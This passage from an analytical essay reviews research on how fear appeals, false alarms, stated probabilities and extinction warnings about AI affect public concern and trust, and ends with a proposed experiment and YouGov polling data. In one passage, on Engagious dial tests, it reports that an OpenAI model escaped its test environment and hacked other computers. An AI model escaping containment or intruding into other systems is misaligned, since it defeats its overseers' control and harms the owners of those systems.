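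Highly frightening messages were about as persuasive as moderately frightening ones. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, the difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The result fits the prediction that people who are numb to large numbers would be only slightly more worried by a higher p(doom).

Two features of this research limit how well it applies to AI. Most of the experiments dealt with health and included advice, while many extreme numerical claims about AI recommend nothing. Tannenbaum and colleagues also couldn't test whether the source of a message mattered, because most studies didn't describe the source in enough detail. They suspected that warnings from self-interested groups would persuade people less than warnings from a friend or a respected public institution, so this gap is serious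 when the people issuing the warnings run AI companies.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which some health psychologists still think that fear appeals work only in rare cases. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as working. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured what people did. In that study, a flipchart with frightening material led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without it. At least one well-known fear appeal backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts that Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents images of sick children to encourage vaccination, and that the images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

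### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison with AI than smoking is, because the danger is collective and one person's actions barely affect it. Feinberg and Willer (2011) suggested in *Apocalypse Soon?* that dire messages about climate change threaten some people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that these people protect the belief by doubting global warming.

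Researchers ran two small experiments on whether dire messages about global warming can backfire. In one, 97 students first rated statements such as "people get what they deserve", then read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations' climate panel. For half of them, the article ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the rest it ended with possible solutions such as new technology, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world, while those who read the hopeful ending became more open to believing in it, according to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*.

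In the other experiment, 45 online volunteers unscrambled sentences meant to temporarily strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. Half were given sentences saying that justice always prevails, and the rest were given ones saying that it often doesn't. Everyone then watched the same videos about the threat of global warming to children. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that scepticism was 29% higher, and willingness to cut one's own emissions 21% lower, in the group that had read that justice prevails.

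These experiments became a popular argument against apocalyptic messages, but the evidence is weak. They had 142 participants in total. The students' experiment had no group that read the facts without either ending. Everyone in the online experiment saw the same dire videos, so that experiment shows who resists a frightening message but not whether the message is worse than none.

In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues ran a far larger test of 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them presented the facts of climate change in a deliberately gloomy style. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-sorting task that raised real money for planting trees.

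The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other message. But people who read it earned fewer trees in the task than the control group did. No intervention raised the number of trees, and several lowered it, possibly because people who had already worked through an intervention were tired of the survey. Most effects were small and limited to people who weren't sceptical to begin with. Making climate change seem closer to home raised belief more than any other intervention, but only by 2.3%.

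The experiment suggests that gloomy messages weaken belief less than Feinberg and Willer's results imply and prompt less action than campaigners hope, though it was not a replication of their study. The result on sharing may matter most for AI. A frightening claim can spread widely because sharing it takes little effort, and its popularity then makes the public seem readier to act than it is.

### Whether false alarms wear people out

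The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the classic laboratory work on the cry-wolf effect, collected in his 1984 book. He warned volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later warned them again. Their heart rates and the electrical conductance of their skin, both physical signs of fear, rose less after the second warning than after the first. Breznitz concluded that each false alarm makes the next warning less credible.

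People who are less afraid are not necessarily less cautious, so later researchers measured decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students to manage a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000. A computer gave advice each night, and the researchers varied the probability of a freeze at which it recommended salting. With a threshold of 10%, it recommended salt almost every night and was wrong 68% of the time, compared with 53% for a threshold of 40%.

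The 354 students in the final analysis trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms. Their average trust rating rose from 2.33 at the lowest threshold to 2.76 at the highest, on a six-point scale. They also made their worst decisions when false alarms were most frequent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as calling this the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and notes that the effect was moderate.

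Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, so that the computer warned less often, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. With a 40% threshold, the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and the students followed its advice less than with the lower thresholds.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. These estimates control for other influences, such as the strength of the tornado. But false alarms were not randomly assigned, so the places with more of them may differ in ways the analysis missed. The study also measured casualties rather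 than how people responded to warnings, so it cannot show directly that people died because they had stopped responding to them.

Other studies found that false alarms had little or no effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, matched their postcodes to local weather records and asked whether they had taken shelter or other precautions after an earlier alert. The share of local warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether they had. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, slightly more likely to report taking action. While 44% agreed that a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings, 58% said it would make them more likely to listen and follow directions. After two hurricanes in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter also found that earlier unnecessary evacuations had little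 influence on whether residents of the Carolina coast left home again.

The studies that found an effect differed from those that found none in what people could observe. The students in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment learned every morning whether the advice had been right. Residents of the southeastern states thought, on average, that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the local records.

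False alarms also hurt the students more, because every unnecessary salting reduced their balance and their chance of a cash prize. Someone who spends half an hour in a hallway during a tornado warning loses very little, and the people Lim and colleagues surveyed mostly associated false alarms with relief and gratitude.

A survey of 804 Americans by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people were less likely to take protective action where the true false-alarm ratio was higher, although the ratio did not predict their beliefs about it. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of their own behaviour, but Trainor's survey also used self-reports, so this method does not fully explain why the findings conflict. Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms do some damage, particularly when they are frequent, visible and expensive, but that people tolerate far more of them than the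 fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their errors, because transparency can limit scepticism about both the message and its source.

### What a number does to the speaker's credibility

LeClerc and Joslyn also gave some students the probability of a freeze along with the computer's advice. These students made better decisions, followed the advice more and trusted the forecasts somewhat more. Adding the probability worked better than reducing the false alarms.

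*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) describes a game with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw a recommendation based on that probability, and others saw both or neither. The most revealing rounds were those in which the best choice was the opposite of the sensible choice without a forecast. These rounds resemble real warnings that ask people to interrupt their normal lives. When the cost was high, students who saw the probability made the best choice in 88% of these rounds, while students who saw only the recommendation did so in 62%. When the cost was low, the figures were 94% and 68%.

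Students in every group with a forecast became less willing to make this kind of choice as false alarms accumulated, but the decline was largest among those who saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok argue that a recommendation sounds certain, so a bad outcome seems to prove it wrong, whereas a 70% chance allows for the other 30%. In a follow-up with 118 students, explaining the calculation behind the recommendations did not make up for leaving out the probabilities.

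In a 2019 study by Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark, participants read an expert's forecast that a geological event, such as a volcanic eruption, was unlikely. The forecast gave the chance in words, as a number such as 20%, as a numerical range, or as words and numbers together. Participants then learned that the event had happened. The expert lost credibility, even though an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five and the forecast was not necessarily wrong. The loss was smallest when the forecast was purely numerical, whether a single figure or a range. In later experiments, Jenkins and Harris found this advantage only for low probabilities. Using numbers seems to protect experts' credibility when an event they called unlikely happens, but not when an event they called likely doesn't.

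In an earlier road-salting experiment, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found that forecast errors can reduce trust even after the forecasts become accurate. Students' trust in accurate forecasts averaged 2.86 out of 5 when the forecasts had been accurate from the start, but 2.36 when they followed two months' worth of forecasts with errors twice as large. Students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more overall, but their trust fell by about as much as everyone else's when the errors grew. These results are consistent with the view that trust is easier to lose than to regain, although the experiment lasted less than an hour.

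Admitting uncertainty reduces credibility less than many experts fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments in 2020 with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They presented facts about subjects such as unemployment and global warming, and told some readers that the figure was uncertain, either in words or with a numerical range. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. The figures described the present, so the results may not extend to guesses about the future. Still, a technologist who said "somewhere between 1% and 20%" would probably be trusted only slightly less than one who said "10%".

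More studies have measured how common exaggeration is than have tested its effect on trust. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases from British universities and found that 40% gave more direct advice than the research article did. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release had done so. This suggests that claims are often exaggerated before they reach journalists, though it doesn't show what readers think when they find out about the exaggeration.

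In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge two witnesses in a court case. One was confident about everything, and the other was confident about the main facts but unsure of a minor detail. People found the fully confident witness more credible until they learned that both had been wrong about the detail, and then they believed the less confident witness more. Jakob Jensen found something similar in science news in 2008. The 601 students in his experiment trusted scientists more when an article reported the limitations of a cancer study and attributed the caution to the scientists who had done the study.

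Neither experiment tested a speaker who knowingly inflates a number. But they suggest that listeners judge misplaced confidence more harshly than error, so a person who says "I don't know, but perhaps 10%" risks less than one who presents the same figure as a measurement.

### Which results apply to a danger that may happen only once

The findings on fear appeals probably apply in part to warnings about extinction. People tend to avoid frightening subjects they can't do anything about, whether or not the danger has happened before. But the average effect of 0.29 comes mostly from people who received advice they could follow themselves, such as getting vaccinated. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI may only be able to vote, sign something or share the message. The climate experiments are therefore a better guide to concern about AI, and they found small changes in belief and a larger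 rise in sharing.

The false-alarm experiments are harder to apply to warnings of extinction. The students in them saw dozens of outcomes and could gradually learn how accurate the forecasts were, but people can only observe false alarms about extinction, because nobody survives a correct warning. In 2021 David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe from the previous half-century and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. Any list of apocalyptic forecasts will accumulate failures in this way, whether or not the forecasters were reasonable.

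The road-salting game shows why reasonable warnings can often be false alarms. Taking a precaution is worthwhile on average if:

probability of the harm > cost of the precaution / size of the loss

If salting the roads costs $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads causes a $5,000 loss, salting makes sense whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, even though most nights with a 20% or 30% chance will turn out mild. The loss from extinction is so large that a 1% chance could justify expensive precautions. If people warned about every 1% danger, and their estimates were accurate, 99 in every 100 warnings would be false alarms. Listeners who judge warnings by how often the disaster happens will lose trust in people who were right to warn them.

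How much trust they should lose depends on the number. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that an expert is right to put the chance of catastrophe within a decade at 10% and that a sceptic is right to put it at zero. If the decade passes safely, the probability that the expert was right becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

So it has barely moved from 50%. If the expert had said 70%, it would drop to about 23%. The calculation assumes that nobody reduced the danger in the meantime. If precautions did reduce the danger, even the 70% forecast could have been right when the expert made it.

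People will reason like this only if they remember the probability. Results from Jenkins and colleagues and from Bolton and Katok suggest that giving a number helps, because it reminds people that the speaker allowed for the other outcome. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and a safe decade would not disprove that. But if the number gets lost in retelling, and listeners remember only that an Anthropic researcher said AI would kill everyone by the 2030s, it will look as though he cried wolf.

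## Experiments on messages about AI

Since 2023, academics and campaigners have run similar experiments with warnings about AI. Most recruited people online, gave them something short to read and asked for their opinions a few minutes later. The results show fairly clearly whether a warning of catastrophe raises concern, but they provide much less evidence about trust. Hardly any experimenters tried to separate the effect of a number from the effect of the words around it.

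### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest tests are three experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran between February and June 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes the experiments, which tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

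They divided the participants at random into four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present problems such as bias, another read about AI's benefits, and the last read nothing. The headlines came from real stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject rather than tone. In the first and third experiments, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. In the second and third, they rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The catastrophe headlines had these effects:

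| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
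| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is under 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and testing that many is likely to produce a few significant results by chance.

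The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by a quarter of a point, which is only about 6% of the range of a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

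Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that their capability question might mix up how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. The ratings in the table also do not measure worry directly. Someone could decide that AI is capable of wiping out humanity without feeling more anxious, perhaps because the danger seems far off. Ratings of present harms rose in the first experiment too, though by less, which suggests that part of the effect was a general unease about AI that any alarming article might produce.

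All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. *Paper Summary* describes Alexia Georgiadis's study of extinction warnings among Americans and Dutch people. One of its readers pointed out that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, which partly addresses this objection.

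People's opinions still changed two years later, when AI was far more capable and familiar. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether anthropomorphic wording, which describes AI as if it were a person who thinks or decides, changes people's views. Their 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about AI. The anthropomorphic wording made little or no difference.

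To check that a text could change opinions within one session, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles about severe dangers. One excerpt warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, these participants thought AI's effect on society was less positive. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning that their answers were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. This is very strong evidence of a change, but even a small change can produce a large Bayes factor.

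These participants also lost confidence in the safety testing of AI, though that result is less certain because the questions before and after the reading were different and everyone got them in the same order. Hou and colleagues couldn't tell whether the participants had become more afraid of losing control of AI, and they found evidence against any change in views about AI replacing workers. People who read dire articles seem to think worse of AI in general without necessarily adopting each fear the articles describe.

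### Hearing an expert's number

The closest thing to a test of a stated probability is informal. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants gave their p(doom), defined here as the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their p(doom) again.

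Respondents' first answers averaged 24%, and their median of 11% was higher than the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. After reading an argument, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3%. The argument that did worst appealed to expert opinion, telling people that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction.

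Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 11% and then learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate, and anchoring would pull it the same way. A commenter on the polls made roughly this argument and added that many respondents probably state a higher p(doom) than they believe, since the world would look very different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

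If this explanation is right, the effect of a number depends on whether it is above or below the listener's own estimate. A warning of 10%, which is twice the researchers' median, would barely change the typical respondent's estimate. It might still raise concern, because people can worry more after learning that engineers share their estimate. But the evidence is weak, because only about 45 people read each argument, and AI Impacts calls the exercise a "small and scrappy poll".

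The polls are more useful for what they show about survey methods. People who chose among ready-made ranges gave substantially lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider, probably because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. AI Impacts also included a decoy among the eleven arguments, presenting the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. The decoy ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom), yet respondents rated it the third most compelling argument.

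Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a much more encouraging result from 100 Americans, 20 of whom were friends and relatives. Each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% said it made them more concerned. One text relied on expert opinion and included the researchers' 5%. Its effect didn't differ significantly from that of the others, but with so few readers per text, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

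Most of the gap between Wilson's 79% and AI Impacts' 20% probably comes from the difference in their questions. AI Impacts asked for the same estimate twice. Wilson asked people who had just read about the danger of AI how the text had changed their concern, and they could easily guess which answer he hoped for.

The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk may have felt similar pressure. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that advanced AI poses a threat of extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how persuasive Soares was, and he and Kestin were its two authors.

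Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after the event, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times. Participants chose among seven ranges, and the mean was calculated from the midpoints. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because it moved up by only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The audience was self-selected and spent an hour with a skilled advocate. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from answering the same questions twice.

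The change was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Confidence also rose, most among people who had known little beforehand. If newcomers change their estimates most readily, a claim may have less effect each time the public hears it, but data from one evening cannot show that.

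### Victims, statistics and everyday harms

A claim that 300 million jobs are at risk gives the scale of a problem without describing anyone affected. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, Tabi Ward and colleagues tested whether this omission affects concern about AI. They wrote short stories about risks such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants read one version of one story and rated their concern about AI before and after.

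All the stories raised concern, but those about a victim raised it significantly more, as the theory of the identifiable victim predicts. Participants also found the victim stories more vivid. In a mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing an effect through an intermediate variable, vividness accounted for the difference. Ward and colleagues did not assign vividness at random, so something else that came with a named victim, such as pity, could have been the cause. The most compelling story was an invented one about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, so a story about one person can convey a catastrophic risk.

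Describing AI problems in more detail does not seem to raise concern much. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 experiment in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. Half read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. Readers of the longer description of superintelligence were asked to imagine a billion AIs working together, and AIs that could do 1,000 hours of research in the time a person takes to do one minute. But people who read the longer descriptions were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over all 16 problems, and the difference was not statistically significant.

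With 200 people in each group, an experimenter has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.28 standard deviations. The average fear appeal has an effect of about that size, so Travis M. could easily have missed a smaller one. Many participants were also worried from the start, which left less room for their worry to increase. The two experiments are compatible because Ward and colleagues changed what the story was about, whereas Travis M. added information to a list that already named 16 dangers.

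How concerned people are is a poor guide to which message they would act on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, a participant saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as highly important.

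Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the answer, since their stated aim is to mobilise the public behind policies that reduce AI's risks. They think the danger is real, so they have no obvious reason to play down extinction, but they had a theory of why extinction messages fail. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about events unlike anything they have known. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for this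 theory because it changed public opinion. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities, so nuclear war was not abstract to them.

A bigger problem is that the method only ranks messages against each other. One has to come last in every round, even if all four would raise concern, so a low score does not show that extinction warnings have no effect or a bad one. The choices also depend on what people judge to be compelling, and the success of AI Impacts' music argument suggests that this is a poor guide to what changes minds. The results do fit those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants also put present harms first, and they seem to show that people give extinction a lower priority than concerns about jobs and children.

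A precedent can make an extinction warning more persuasive, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by the research firm Engagious. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. In July 2026, Engagious told its groups that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

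In August Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other computers. Most participants had never heard of it. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. But it did not assign participants at random, gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, this is the only one of these tests to use the executives themselves as a reason to worry. The groups also heard a script in favour of AI, and did not believe many of its promises of rapid improvements in health, food production and prosperity. Magnitude claims can therefore fail as promises too, although the script may have been weak partly because of who wrote it.

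A master's student at Oxford tested emotional appeals about extinction on 1,200 Americans for a dissertation. Fear and the credibility of the message had the most effect on how risky people thought AI was. Telling people that regulation could work seemed to increase support for it even more than frightening them did, much as health warnings are stronger when they assure people that the recommended action works.

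### Trust in the technology and trust in the messenger

Several experiments have measured trust, but usually in the technology rather than in the people who make claims about it. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel three short news excerpts, on language, medicine and dating. One group read about advances in AI, and the other read about scientific work without AI in the same fields. Participants then rated how much they trusted each advance, based on what they had read, on a five-point scale.

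People trusted the AI advances less in every field, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. Lower excitement, a weaker sense that the advances benefit humanity, greater fear and poorer understanding together accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine but 46% in language. Of these, fear had the largest influence in language, and excitement had the largest in medicine.

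The excerpts differed in more than the presence of AI. The AI text on dating was about people's relationships with chatbots such as Replika, while the comparison text was about brain chemicals involved in romantic love. Trusting a chatbot as a partner is different from trusting a finding about the brain, so 1.22 probably overstates the distrust that the label "AI" produces. The experiment shows how cautiously people receive news about AI, but not what they think of whoever reports it.

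*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 384 people received some form of structured information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions, and 116 received none. Those who received the information trusted chatbots 0.45 standard deviations less, but were not significantly less confident that they could judge when to rely on one. This is probably a good result for a health warning, but it concerns trust in chatbots, not in whoever gives the warning.

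Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the messenger in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI would help the environment, to read that it would harm it, or to read nothing. The message about harm compared AI's energy use with that of whole countries. In each group that read a message, half got it from a scientist and half from a journalist.

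Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and those who read no message gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive message raised the rating by about 21 points and the negative one lowered it by about 29, much larger effects than Hoes and Gilardi found. Few people hold firm opinions about AI's use of electricity, and the question followed directly from the text. The negative message also changed opinions on subjects it hadn't mentioned. People who read it were 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and 5.4 points more supportive of environmental regulation of AI companies.

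The messenger made little difference. The negative message lowered the rating by 28 points when a scientist gave it and 30 when a journalist did, and the messenger significantly affected only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a smart fridge. The speaker's identity may still matter for a warning about extinction. Scientists and journalists both look like outsiders, and neither profits from the sale of AI. Most p(doom) claims are unusual because the speaker is building the technology they warn about, and Brodeur and colleagues did not test a messenger like that.

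A study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, comes a little closer to the question. For *AI X-risk in the News*, the group asked people to rate the danger from 0 to 10 before and after they read an article or watched a video about extinction from AI. It also examined whether the effect was stronger among people who trusted the source more, but not whether the warnings changed that trust.

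### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the number in an otherwise identical warning about AI, or measured how a numerical claim changed people's trust in the person who made it. In a simple trial, participants would read a short news report in which someone says that AI could cause human extinction by 2050. The speaker would either call this "a serious chance" or put the chance at 1%, 10% or 50%. The speaker would be the chief executive of an AI company, a researcher who had resigned from one, or a professor with no ties to the industry. The twelve versions would otherwise be identical, and a further group would read an unrelated article.

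The measures matter as much as the texts:

| Measure | Question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | Type a probability into an empty box, a week before reading and again afterwards | Ready-made ranges lower the answers, and a number's effect may depend on the reader's starting point |
| Concern | Rate worry about AI from 0 to 10 | Worry can change while the estimate stays the same |
| Priority | Rank AI among ten political issues | Most people will call almost any danger important |
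| Perceived exaggeration | Did the speaker overstate the danger, understate it or get it about right? | People may believe a claim is sincere and still think it too large |
| Trust in the speaker | Rate competence, honesty and good intentions separately | One of these can fall while another rises |
| Trust in AI companies | Give the same three ratings | Readers may admire the person who resigned and blame the firm |
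| Action | Choose whether to give part of a small payment to charity | Sharing a warning costs nothing |

Numbing would leave readers of the 1%, 10% and 50% versions equally concerned, while anchoring would make their own estimates rise with the number they read. The evidence from AI Impacts suggests that the 1% version might reassure people whose estimates were higher than that before reading it. Trust is the hardest measure to predict, because a higher figure could make a chief executive seem both more honest and more reckless.

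A common rule of thumb gives the number of people an experimenter needs in each group:

people per group ≈ 16 / (smallest effect worth detecting)²

To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about a third of the average effect of a fear appeal, the trial needs 1,600 readers for each of the four ways of stating the risk and 1,600 more for the unrelated article. The total of 8,000 is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The trial would still be weak at testing whether a bigger number reduces trust in the chief executive more than trust in the professor. Each combination of speaker and statement would have about 530 readers, enough to detect a difference between the two reductions only if it were roughly 0.24 standard deviations or larger.

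An experiment on messages about AI would need more than one session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open conversation with an AI assistant moved people's views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion had very little effect. The two methods differed in more than length, but the contrast gives reason to doubt that the effect of one reading would last or build up.

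Researchers could send participants a warning every week for eight weeks. One group would hear the same speaker say 10% each time, a second would hear one speaker raise the figure from 10% to 50%, and a third would hear eight different speakers each say 10%. If listeners judge speakers by how selectively they warn, repeated warnings should lose their effect fastest when they all come from one person. The researchers would then repeat all the questions after a day, a month and six months. If a third of the participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 12,000 people to end with 8,000.

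An invented speaker gives a cleaner comparison, but the researchers would have to tell participants about the deception at the end, and six months is a long time to mislead people about extinction. They could use real statements for the longer part instead. The September 2026 warning of a one-in-ten chance is available with and without the aeroplane comparison. Axios suggests that people outside the labs increasingly hear such warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment, and the researchers could check this by asking participants what they think the speaker meant. They could also include a smaller real forecast by the same speaker, such as a task the speaker expects AI to manage within four months, so that participants would know by the last round of questions whether it had come true.

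## Polls on AI from 2023 to August 2026

Experiments measure a message's effect within minutes, while polls can show whether concern and trust change over years, but only if a pollster asks similar groups of people the same question more than once. Few surveys on AI do this, according to Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics. Several American pollsters, however, have repeated their questions since 2023, when technologists' warnings of extinction first got wide attention.

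### Concern about extinction

Since April 2023, YouGov, a polling company whose respondents have signed up to take surveys, has regularly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Results after that first poll come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the lowest figure.

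| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is larger:

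margin for the difference = √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The 9-point rise between late 2024 and spring 2026 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov also recorded 37% in March 2025. The evidence that the 6-point rise from then to June was more than chance is borderline.

Concern hardly changed over the three years as a whole. Six months after the scientists' May 2023 statement on extinction, it was slightly lower than in April. Concern could have risen briefly in between, but the statement seems to have left no lasting increase. If each warning added to the effect of earlier ones, concern should have climbed well above its 2023 level. If people had simply grown tired of warnings, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, concern should not have recovered after 2024.

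Other worries moved in different directions. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. But the share of workers who thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Fear of extinction was not just a side effect of fear for jobs, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that existential and immediate risks belong to separate factors.

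### Concern about AI in general

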